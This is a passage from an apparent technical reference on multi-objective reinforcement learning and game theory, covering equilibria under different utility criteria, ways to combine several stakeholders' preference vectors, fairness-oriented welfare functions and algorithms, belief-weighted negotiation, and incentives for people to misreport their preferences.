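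Whatever player 1 does, player 2 can bring the average to (2, 2), for example by answering left with right. Player 1 then has a utility of 8. But by always playing left or always playing right, player 1 can make the average at least as lopsided as (3, 1), which gives a utility of 10. Player 2 then wants to rebalance, so at least one player always wants to change. Under ESR, the game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays middle and player 1 tosses a coin between left and right. Player 1 gets a utility of 10 in every round, and the average of (2, 2) across rounds does not matter.

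The cause is player 1's dislike of mixing. Nash's existence proof requires any mixture of two best replies to be a best reply too. Here left and right are both best replies to middle, but under SER their mixture is worth only 8.

Ropke and colleagues show that an equilibrium under SER exists in finite one-move games if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors never has lower utility than the worse of the two. Weighted sums, the utility equal to the smaller entry, and the smooth Tchebycheff utility all meet both conditions. A utility that equals progress when safety reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise, is quasiconcave but not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it.

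They also prove that strictly convex utilities do not guarantee a stable pair of strategies, using a game with two actions per player. Both players have the utility $v_1^2+v_2^2$, and player 1 wants to match player 2's action while player 2 wants to avoid a match. In an ordinary game of this kind, both would toss coins. But if player 2 tosses a coin here, player 1's average payoff is (1.5, 0) from one action and (0, 1.5) from the other, each with a utility of 2.25. If player 1 also tosses a coin, the average is (0.75, 0.75), with a utility of about 1.13. Player 1 therefore never randomizes, and neither does player 2. When both play fixed actions, one of them always wants to switch, so no pair is stable.

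A shared signal can sometimes restore stability. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. In the (Im)balancing act, the device can always recommend middle to player 2, and recommend left to player 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. This is stable if the device draws the recommendation once and keeps it, because player 1 then gets 10 by following either recommendation. If the device draws a new recommendation every round and player 1 judges the average over all rounds, obeying gives (2.5, 1.5), worth 8.5. Player 1 therefore disobeys, since always playing left gives (3, 1), worth 10. According to the analysis, the game has no correlated equilibrium when players judge the average over all rounds.

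Players in the same game may also use different criteria. Ropke and colleagues describe a small gym where an occasional visitor judges each workout and an athlete judges the average of a training schedule. The athlete's utility is cardio multiplied by strength. In equilibrium, the visitor always runs and the athlete runs half the time and lifts half the time, which gives the athlete an average of 2.5 for both cardio and strength and a utility of 6.25. Modelling the athlete as judging single workouts would instead give equilibria in which the athlete always runs or always lifts, each with a utility of 4.

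## Whether preference vectors can represent several stakeholders

People with different priorities may have to share a system, even when a weighted sum describes each person's priorities perfectly. Commuters and residents, for example, use the same traffic signals, which can follow only one plan at a time. Serving them all takes weights on objectives, which express how much one person cares about, say, speed compared with safety, and weights on people, which express how much each person's interests count. A preference vector has entries only for objectives, so someone has to set the weights on people before the vector reaches the network.

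Suppose stakeholder $j$'s utility is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where the return vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the same for all stakeholders. Let $\lambda_j$ be the weight on stakeholder $j$, with all $\lambda_j$ non-negative and summing to 1. Then
$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}) = \Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\mathbf{w}_j\Big)\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$
The left side is the group's weighted average utility, and the right side is the return scored with the group's weighted average preference vector. An operator who wants to maximize this average utility can therefore average the preference vectors with the same weights and give the result to any preference-conditioned policy.

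The merged vector no longer shows how the operator combined the two kinds of weights. If the stakeholders' vectors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) and the first person counts three times as much as the second, the average is (0.65, 0.35). Two people with equal influence who both hold (0.65, 0.35) produce the same vector. (Examples in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

The equation also fails if utilities are nonlinear, or if each person receives a separate return vector. In the second case, the average utility is a weighted sum of every person's return on every objective, which $K$ weights cannot express.

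### Harsanyi's theorem and the problem of units

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, for a fixed group of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions:

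- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which represents what is better for the group, does so too.
- If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the overall ranking does the same. If someone also ranks it strictly higher, so does the overall ranking.

Under these conditions, the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected sum of the individuals' utilities, if those utilities are suitably scaled.

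The theorem shows that some weights on people exist, but that proviso leaves their values open. Doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices between lotteries, but it doubles their influence on the sum.

Critics also dispute the second condition. Suppose one policy gives the north of a city a quiet night, another gives the south one, and the overall ranking treats the two policies as equally good. Expected utility theory then requires the ranking to treat a coin toss between them as equally good too, although many people would call the toss fairer. Sen and Weymark separately object that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that this dispute is about the meaning of "well-being", which had no definite numerical scale before decision theory supplied one.

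Adding up utilities still requires comparing them between people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A sum requires comparable differences in utility, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss. A rule that favors the worst-off person has to identify that person, which requires comparable utility levels. He considers such comparisons fallible but meaningful for ordinary pleasures and calamities. They may be impossible for some cultural tastes, such as a taste for a form of abstract art that the observer cannot appreciate.

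Preference vectors implicitly compare stakeholders' utilities. Because each vector's weights sum to 1, one extra unit on every objective is worth exactly 1 to everybody. A compromise made by averaging the vectors therefore depends on the objectives' units. With equal influence, the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) average to (0.5, 0.5). If the first objective's units change so that its returns become ten times larger, the same priorities are described by about (0.29, 0.71) and (0.02, 0.98). These average to (0.155, 0.845), which corresponds to about (0.65, 0.35) in the old units. The compromise has moved toward the first person, although nobody's priorities have changed, because rescaling the weights to sum to 1 multiplied that person's utility by about 3.6 and the other's by only 1.2.

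An operator can keep arbitrary units from distorting stakeholders' preferences by fixing the units first and asking about concrete exchanges, such as how many seconds of delay they would accept to prevent one near miss. The answers give each person's exchange rate between objectives. The operator still has to judge how much one person's seconds should count relative to another's.

### What an average leaves out

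A group in which everyone has the preference vector (0.5, 0.5) has the same average as a group split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy that receives only the average must treat the two groups alike.

| Group | Utilities under (10, 0) | Utilities under (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at (0.5, 0.5) | 5 for everyone | 4.5 for everyone |
| Half at (1, 0), half at (0, 1) | 10 for half, 0 for half | 4 for half, 5 for half |

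Both groups have an average utility of 5 under the first policy and 4.5 under the second, so averaging selects the first policy, (10, 0), for both. Everyone in the united group prefers this policy, but it gives half of the divided group zero utility.

A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, which can depend on how the utilities are distributed. The supplement to *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three common ones. Minimum welfare is the utility of the worst-off person. Nash welfare is the product of all utilities. The generalized Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum with weights that never increase, so a lower utility counts at least as much as a higher one. With equal weights it is the average, and with all the weight on the lowest utility it is minimum welfare.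 Minimum welfare and Nash welfare both select (4, 5) for the divided group and (10, 0) for the united group.

These rules differ more gradually when many trade-offs are possible. Suppose the best achievable returns form a quarter circle of radius 10, from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Two people have the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) and a third has (0.2, 0.8).

| What the operator maximizes | Returns | Each of the two | The third |
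|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | (8.32, 5.55) | 7.77 | 6.10 |
| Product of utilities | (8.04, 5.94) | 7.62 | 6.36 |
| Utility of the worst-off person | (7.07, 7.07) | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Maximizing the product of utilities moves the chosen point a little from the majority toward the minority. The worst-off rule ignores the size of each side, so it would choose the same point for 99 people against one as for one against one. The product also partly avoids the problem of units, because doubling one person's utility doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. However, the product depends on the zero point of each utility, so the operator has to decide what counts as getting nothing.

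A system that uses such rules does not necessarily need to give its network the full preference profile, which the actors in Li and colleagues' global-preference method receive. If the achievable returns form a convex set and the welfare function is smooth, concave and increasing, the point that maximizes welfare is also optimal for the single preference vector proportional to
$$\sum_j \frac{\partial W}{\partial u_j}\,\mathbf{w}_j,$$
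where $W$ is the welfare function, $u_j$ is person $j$'s utility and the derivatives are taken at that point. When $W$ is the product of utilities, each person's weight is proportional to $1/u_j$, so people with low utility count more. In the example, this gives (0.575, 0.425), compared with the plain average of (0.6, 0.4).

The operator could send (0.575, 0.425) to an ordinary conditioned policy, but would first have to work out which returns are achievable. If the front has a flat face, other returns may tie for best under that vector. A network conditioned on the full profile could learn the calculation, but its input would be much larger. For 100 people and five objectives, the profile contains 400 independent numbers, compared with four for a single vector. When the rule treats people alike, the network only needs a count of how many people hold each vector.

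### Algorithms that optimize fairness

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies bandit problems in which each agent has its own preference vector. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to discover their average rewards. Here the rewards are vectors, and the learner seeks the probabilities of choosing each arm that maximize the product of the agents' expected utilities. Suppose one arm returns (10, 0) and the other (0, 10), and two agents have the preference vector (1, 0) while a third has (0, 1). Always choosing the first arm maximizes the agents' average utility, but choosing it two thirds of the time maximizes the product, so each arm is chosen in proportion to the number of agents who prefer it.

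*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports an argument for this rule from a 2022 analysis by Mandal and Gan. They found that Nash welfare is the only common fairness objective that satisfies all the natural axioms for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Minimum welfare and the generalized Gini function do not. This favors the product if one accepts their axioms, but someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off person would not accept them all.

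Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairDICE* that linear scalarization cannot express Nash or minimum welfare. Their algorithm directly maximizes a non-linear welfare function. It learns from a fixed dataset and does not need to search over preference weights.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) adds fairness to preference-conditioned Q-learning. It treats each objective as a separate user, so the weight on an objective is also the weight on a person. A designer can put the general problem in this form by giving the algorithm a new reward vector whose entry for each stakeholder $j$ is $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$.

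Their first algorithm, F-MDQ, replaces the weighted sum in the envelope method of Yang and colleagues with the generalized Gini function. The second, FN-MDQ, also gives the network the rewards collected so far, because under a non-linear rule the best choice of future rewards depends on past ones. If the first user already has 10 and the second has nothing, adding (0, 10) is fairer than adding (5, 5), although (5, 5) would be fairer if both had started with nothing. The third algorithm, FNS-MDQ, also randomizes its actions.

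Siddique and colleagues tested these methods in three simulations: conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. Their methods had the highest welfare scores in all three. The table gives hypervolumes over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Conservation ($10^4$) | Resources ($10^5$) | Advertising ($10^9$) |
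|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Fairness did not noticeably reduce solution quality. FNS-MDQ has the highest hypervolume in each column, although its leads in conservation and advertising are smaller than the variation between runs. Evenness alone is a poor measure of fairness. In the resource task, for example, GPI-LS divided its returns evenly but collected little, while FNS-MDQ divided its returns less evenly and had the highest welfare.

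The preference input has a different meaning in these algorithms. The generalized Gini function gives its largest weight to whichever user is worst off, so the weights express how strongly to favor that user. If the algorithm first sorts the weights in descending order, as the definition requires, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equivalent. Siddique and colleagues tested both vectors in the conservation task and criticize the envelope method because its species densities were less balanced. But if a user puts 0.9 on otters and gets more otters, the policy is following the user's weights. Fairness between objectives competes here with control over them, and one vector cannot specify both.

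They also prove that the best policy under the Gini function is always in the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are optimal for some linear weights. This result requires allowing randomization between policies. If only the three policies of the previous section are available, C, at (4, 4), is best under Gini weights of 0.8 on the lower entry and 0.2 on the higher, although it is not optimal for any linear weights. An even mixture of A and B scores higher than C, and this mixture is in the convex coverage set only because it ties with A and B at equal linear weights.

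### When stakeholders hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but stakeholders may disagree about how the world works. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players who might build or buy a machine together and who each judge policies by their own beliefs. They want a Pareto-optimal policy for the machine, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

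In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice if the tint is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

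A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the color would not follow the bet. At equal weights, giving all the cake to one person is worth 15 and splitting it is worth 20, so the robot splits it. Other fixed weights do not help, because the color does not affect how much either person enjoys cake. Critch proves that every policy of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

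The reason lies in how each player calculates an expectation before the robot acts. Let $o$ be an observation, $w_j$ the weight on player $j$, $P^j$ player $j$'s probabilities and $\mathbb{E}^j$ the corresponding expectation. Then
$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U_j] = \sum_o\sum_j w_j\,P^j(o)\,\mathbb{E}^j[U_j\mid o].$$
To maximize the total, the robot has to maximize the inner sum for each observation, where player $j$'s weight is multiplied by $P^j(o)$. After red, Alice's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. With these weights rescaled to sum to 1, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

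Critch's theorem extends this to any number of steps. At each step, the machine evaluates each player's utility using that player's own beliefs. It then multiplies the player's initial weight by the probability that player assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. Players who predicted the observations better therefore gain influence. If the players share the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

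*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) demonstrated the effect in a small grid world. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight moves. By the theorem, those eight successes had reduced the ratio of the second party's weight to the first's to $0.8^8$, or about 17%, of its starting value.

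In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero permanently. Desai and colleagues also simulated how much each losing party still expected to gain. In the world without failures, the second party's expectation stayed high until the agent turned. Its expectation then fell sharply, which would give a party in that position a reason to abandon the agreement.

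These results do not apply directly to the methods described earlier. An operator could update the weights on people after every observation and give the new average vector to a conditioned policy, but the critic would still have only one estimate of the returns, learned from its training environment. The theorem requires a separate estimate under each stakeholder's beliefs. A policy trained with weights fixed within each episode also would not plan for them to change.

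### Whether unanimous agreement is enough

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, see no reason for society to endorse such bets when people agree to them only because their beliefs contradict each other. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel. Mongin (1997), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement "spurious unanimity".

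Their alternative applies the Pareto condition only to choices whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utility function must then be a linear combination of individual utilities, and its beliefs a linear combination of individual beliefs. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's average belief is that red and green are equally likely. The bet is then worth 15 to each and splitting the cake is worth 20, so the robot should split the cake.

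The better approach depends on why the stakeholders share a machine. Two companies that are each free to refuse a contract will judge it by their own beliefs, and Critch wants to make such agreements more attractive than competition. A city's residents have not agreed to let their influence depend on how accurate their forecasts are, and a resident who misjudges traffic still needs a safe street. For a public system, it is easier to defend pooling the beliefs and keeping each person's weight fixed. Averaging is only one way to pool beliefs, though, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that unanimity and respect for people's tastes can still conflict even when everyone shares the same set of possible probabilities.

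There are also practical objections. In the conference reviews published with the grid-world paper (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome, and noted that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality cannot settle a negotiation by itself, because a machine that serves only one player is also Pareto-optimal. A usable agreement has to give each party at least as much as it could get without one.

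Players can gain by misreporting their beliefs, although another reviewer suggested that shifting weights remove the incentive to cheat because players benefit from supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure, while Bob is honest. After red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 5 to 1, and she still gets the whole cake. After green it is 5 to 9, close enough that the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. By Bob's beliefs, he can expect only 18, less than if they always split the cake. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve.

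### Misreported preferences

Alice's trick involves beliefs, but stakeholders can misreport their preference weights in the same way, even if they agree on every probability. The calculations in this part are original to this reference. Two people share a system whose best achievable returns again form a quarter circle of radius 10. Their true weights are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the operator averages the vectors they report.

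| First person reports | Second person reports | First person's true utility | Second person's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) | 7.77 | 6.10 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 1) | 6.10 | 7.77 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 7.07 | 7.07 |

In the second row, the average report is (0.6, 0.4), so the policy returns (8.32, 5.55). The first person gains 0.69 and the second loses 0.97. Each person does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both report extremes. In this example, the average report and the policy's returns are then the same as under truthful reporting, but only because the two people's true weights are mirror images.

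If the first person's true weights are (0.6, 0.4) instead, averaging honest reports gives 6.66 to the first person and 7.77 to the second, a total of 14.42. Both still do best by reporting extremes, which gives each 7.07 and lowers the total to 14.14. The operator also can no longer tell that the first person's preference was mild. In a larger group, each report moves the average less, but anyone whose true weights differ from the average still has an incentive to exaggerate.

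Maximizing the product of the reported utilities weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Under this rule, the first person gets 7.54 by reporting (1, 0) when the second person reports honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting. The table shows the results of four strategyproof rules for the earlier group of three, with two people at (0.8, 0.2) and one at (0.2, 0.8).

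| Rule | Each of the two | The third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, if everyone is honest | 7.77 | 6.10 | 21.63 |
| Median of the reported first weights | 8.25 | 3.88 | 20.37 |
| Vector of one person drawn at random | 6.79 | 5.34 | 18.92 |
| Average, with payments | 7.49 | 5.14 | 20.12 |
| Worst-off person | 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.21 |

Under the median rule, someone on one side of the median cannot pull it closer by reporting a more extreme weight. But the rule also ignores how far the minority's weights are from the median. It has no simple counterpart for three objectives. If three people report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), taking the median for each objective separately gives every objective a weight of zero.

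Drawing one person at random gives no one a reason to misreport their preferences, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and they then get exactly what they asked for. The figures in the table are averages over the draw. This rule has the lowest total because it never produces a compromise between different people's preferences.

With payments, the operator maximizes the sum of reported utilities and charges each person for the utility that others lose because that person participates. In this group, each of the first two pays 0.27 and the third pays 0.96. Exaggerating would then raise a person's payment by at least as much as their gain. The figures exclude the money collected, which the operator must not return in amounts that depend on people's own reports. The rule also requires everyone to value money on the same scale, and a city seems unlikely to charge residents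 for their opinions about safety.

The worst-off rule is strategyproof here because each person's weights sum to 1, which gives everyone the same utility when the two returns are equal. If people favor different objectives, the rule picks the point where the returns are equal, however strong their preferences are. If they all favor the same objective, it follows the person who favors it least. The rule loses little total utility in this example, but it lets one dissenter offset a majority of any size, and changing the units of one objective would change its choice.

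### Learning weights from people

People may find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to state numerical weights. Each choice rules out some weight vectors. If a person prefers a return of (6, 5) to one of (8, 2), their weight on the first objective must be below 0.6. If they also prefer (6, 5) to (3, 7), it must be above 0.4.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) presents a method that learns a reward vector from a teacher's comparisons. The teacher sees two short stretches of behavior and a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, and indicates which stretch is better under those weights or that neither is. Envelope Q-learning then uses the learned rewards to train a preference-conditioned policy. This policy performed about as well as one trained on the true rewards in benchmark tasks, and better in simulated energy management and highway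 driving.

This could spare designers from writing a formula for comfort or smoothness. It does not reveal what any stakeholder wants, because each question tells the teacher which $\mathbf{w}$ to use. A teacher who values safety at 0.8 would have to judge some pairs as if it were worth 0.1. To learn a person's own weights, the researcher would have to keep the reward vector fixed and let people answer for themselves. Mu and colleagues measured how well the learned rewards train a policy, so their results are not evidence that the policy would satisfy a varied group of users.

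Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons also does not make utilities comparable between people. Mu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing one option. For a person whose utility is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, this probability is
$$P(\mathbf{v}\text{ preferred to }\mathbf{v}') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}')}},$$
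where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent answers. Only the product $\beta\mathbf{w}$ can be estimated from the data. If the model leaves out $\beta$ and the operator adds up the estimated utilities, people who answer more consistently will count for more, regardless of how much is at stake for them.

The product of utilities ranks options the same way regardless of such differences in scale, so it is a natural candidate for learning from several people's comparisons, the problem that *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* addresses. But the product also requires a zero point for each person's utility, which comparisons cannot determine because they depend only on the difference in utility between two options.

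Language models raise the same issues. Mu and colleagues note that developers have fine-tuned large models such as GPT-3 on human comparisons. If half the raters always prefer short answers, half always prefer long ones, and the developer fits one reward to all their comparisons, the model learns no preference about length, because the data look the same as if every rater had chosen at random.

Giving the model preference weights as an input can avoid this compromise because each user receives their own answer. One person can put most of the weight on brevity and another on detail, and neither loses anything. Preference vectors work best in this setting, where each one represents a single stakeholder. Weights on people become necessary again when an answer affects someone outside the conversation. A user may want no weight on caution, but the prompt contains no vector for the people whom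 the advice could harm. The developer could set a minimum weight on caution, which would mean deciding how much those people count.

Yu and colleagues' Overcooked agents adapted to real people, but they didn't use a preference vector, and each served one person at a time. A test of shared weights would have to bring together people who disagree, show them the outcome of each rule for combining their preferences, and ask which they accept. It should also record whether people exaggerate their preferences once they understand how the operator combines them.

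### Concerns that no weight can express

A preference vector can express priorities only among the objectives in the reward vector. Suppose the traffic signals are rewarded for speed and safety, but a resident mainly cares about noise. Two signal plans both return (6, 6), but one sends trucks past the resident's bedroom at night. The two plans get the same score under every $\mathbf{w}$. If the noisy plan returned (6.1, 6), it would score higher under every vector with a positive weight on speed, regardless of how many residents objected to the noise.

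People may then use the available weights to express concerns that the vector leaves out. A resident who wants quiet could report (0, 1) because safer plans tend to slow the trucks down. The operator would read this as a concern about accidents and might respond with brighter street lights. Averaging, fair welfare functions and strategyproof rules all start from the reported vectors, so none of them can correct the misunderstanding.

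If people compare two plans with equal return vectors and consistently prefer one, they must care about something the vector leaves out. If that is noise, for example, the designer can measure it and add it as a third objective, but a policy trained on speed and safety will need more training before it can respond to the new weight. Someone also has to decide whose complaints justify a new objective, and people who are never shown the plans have no say in that decision.
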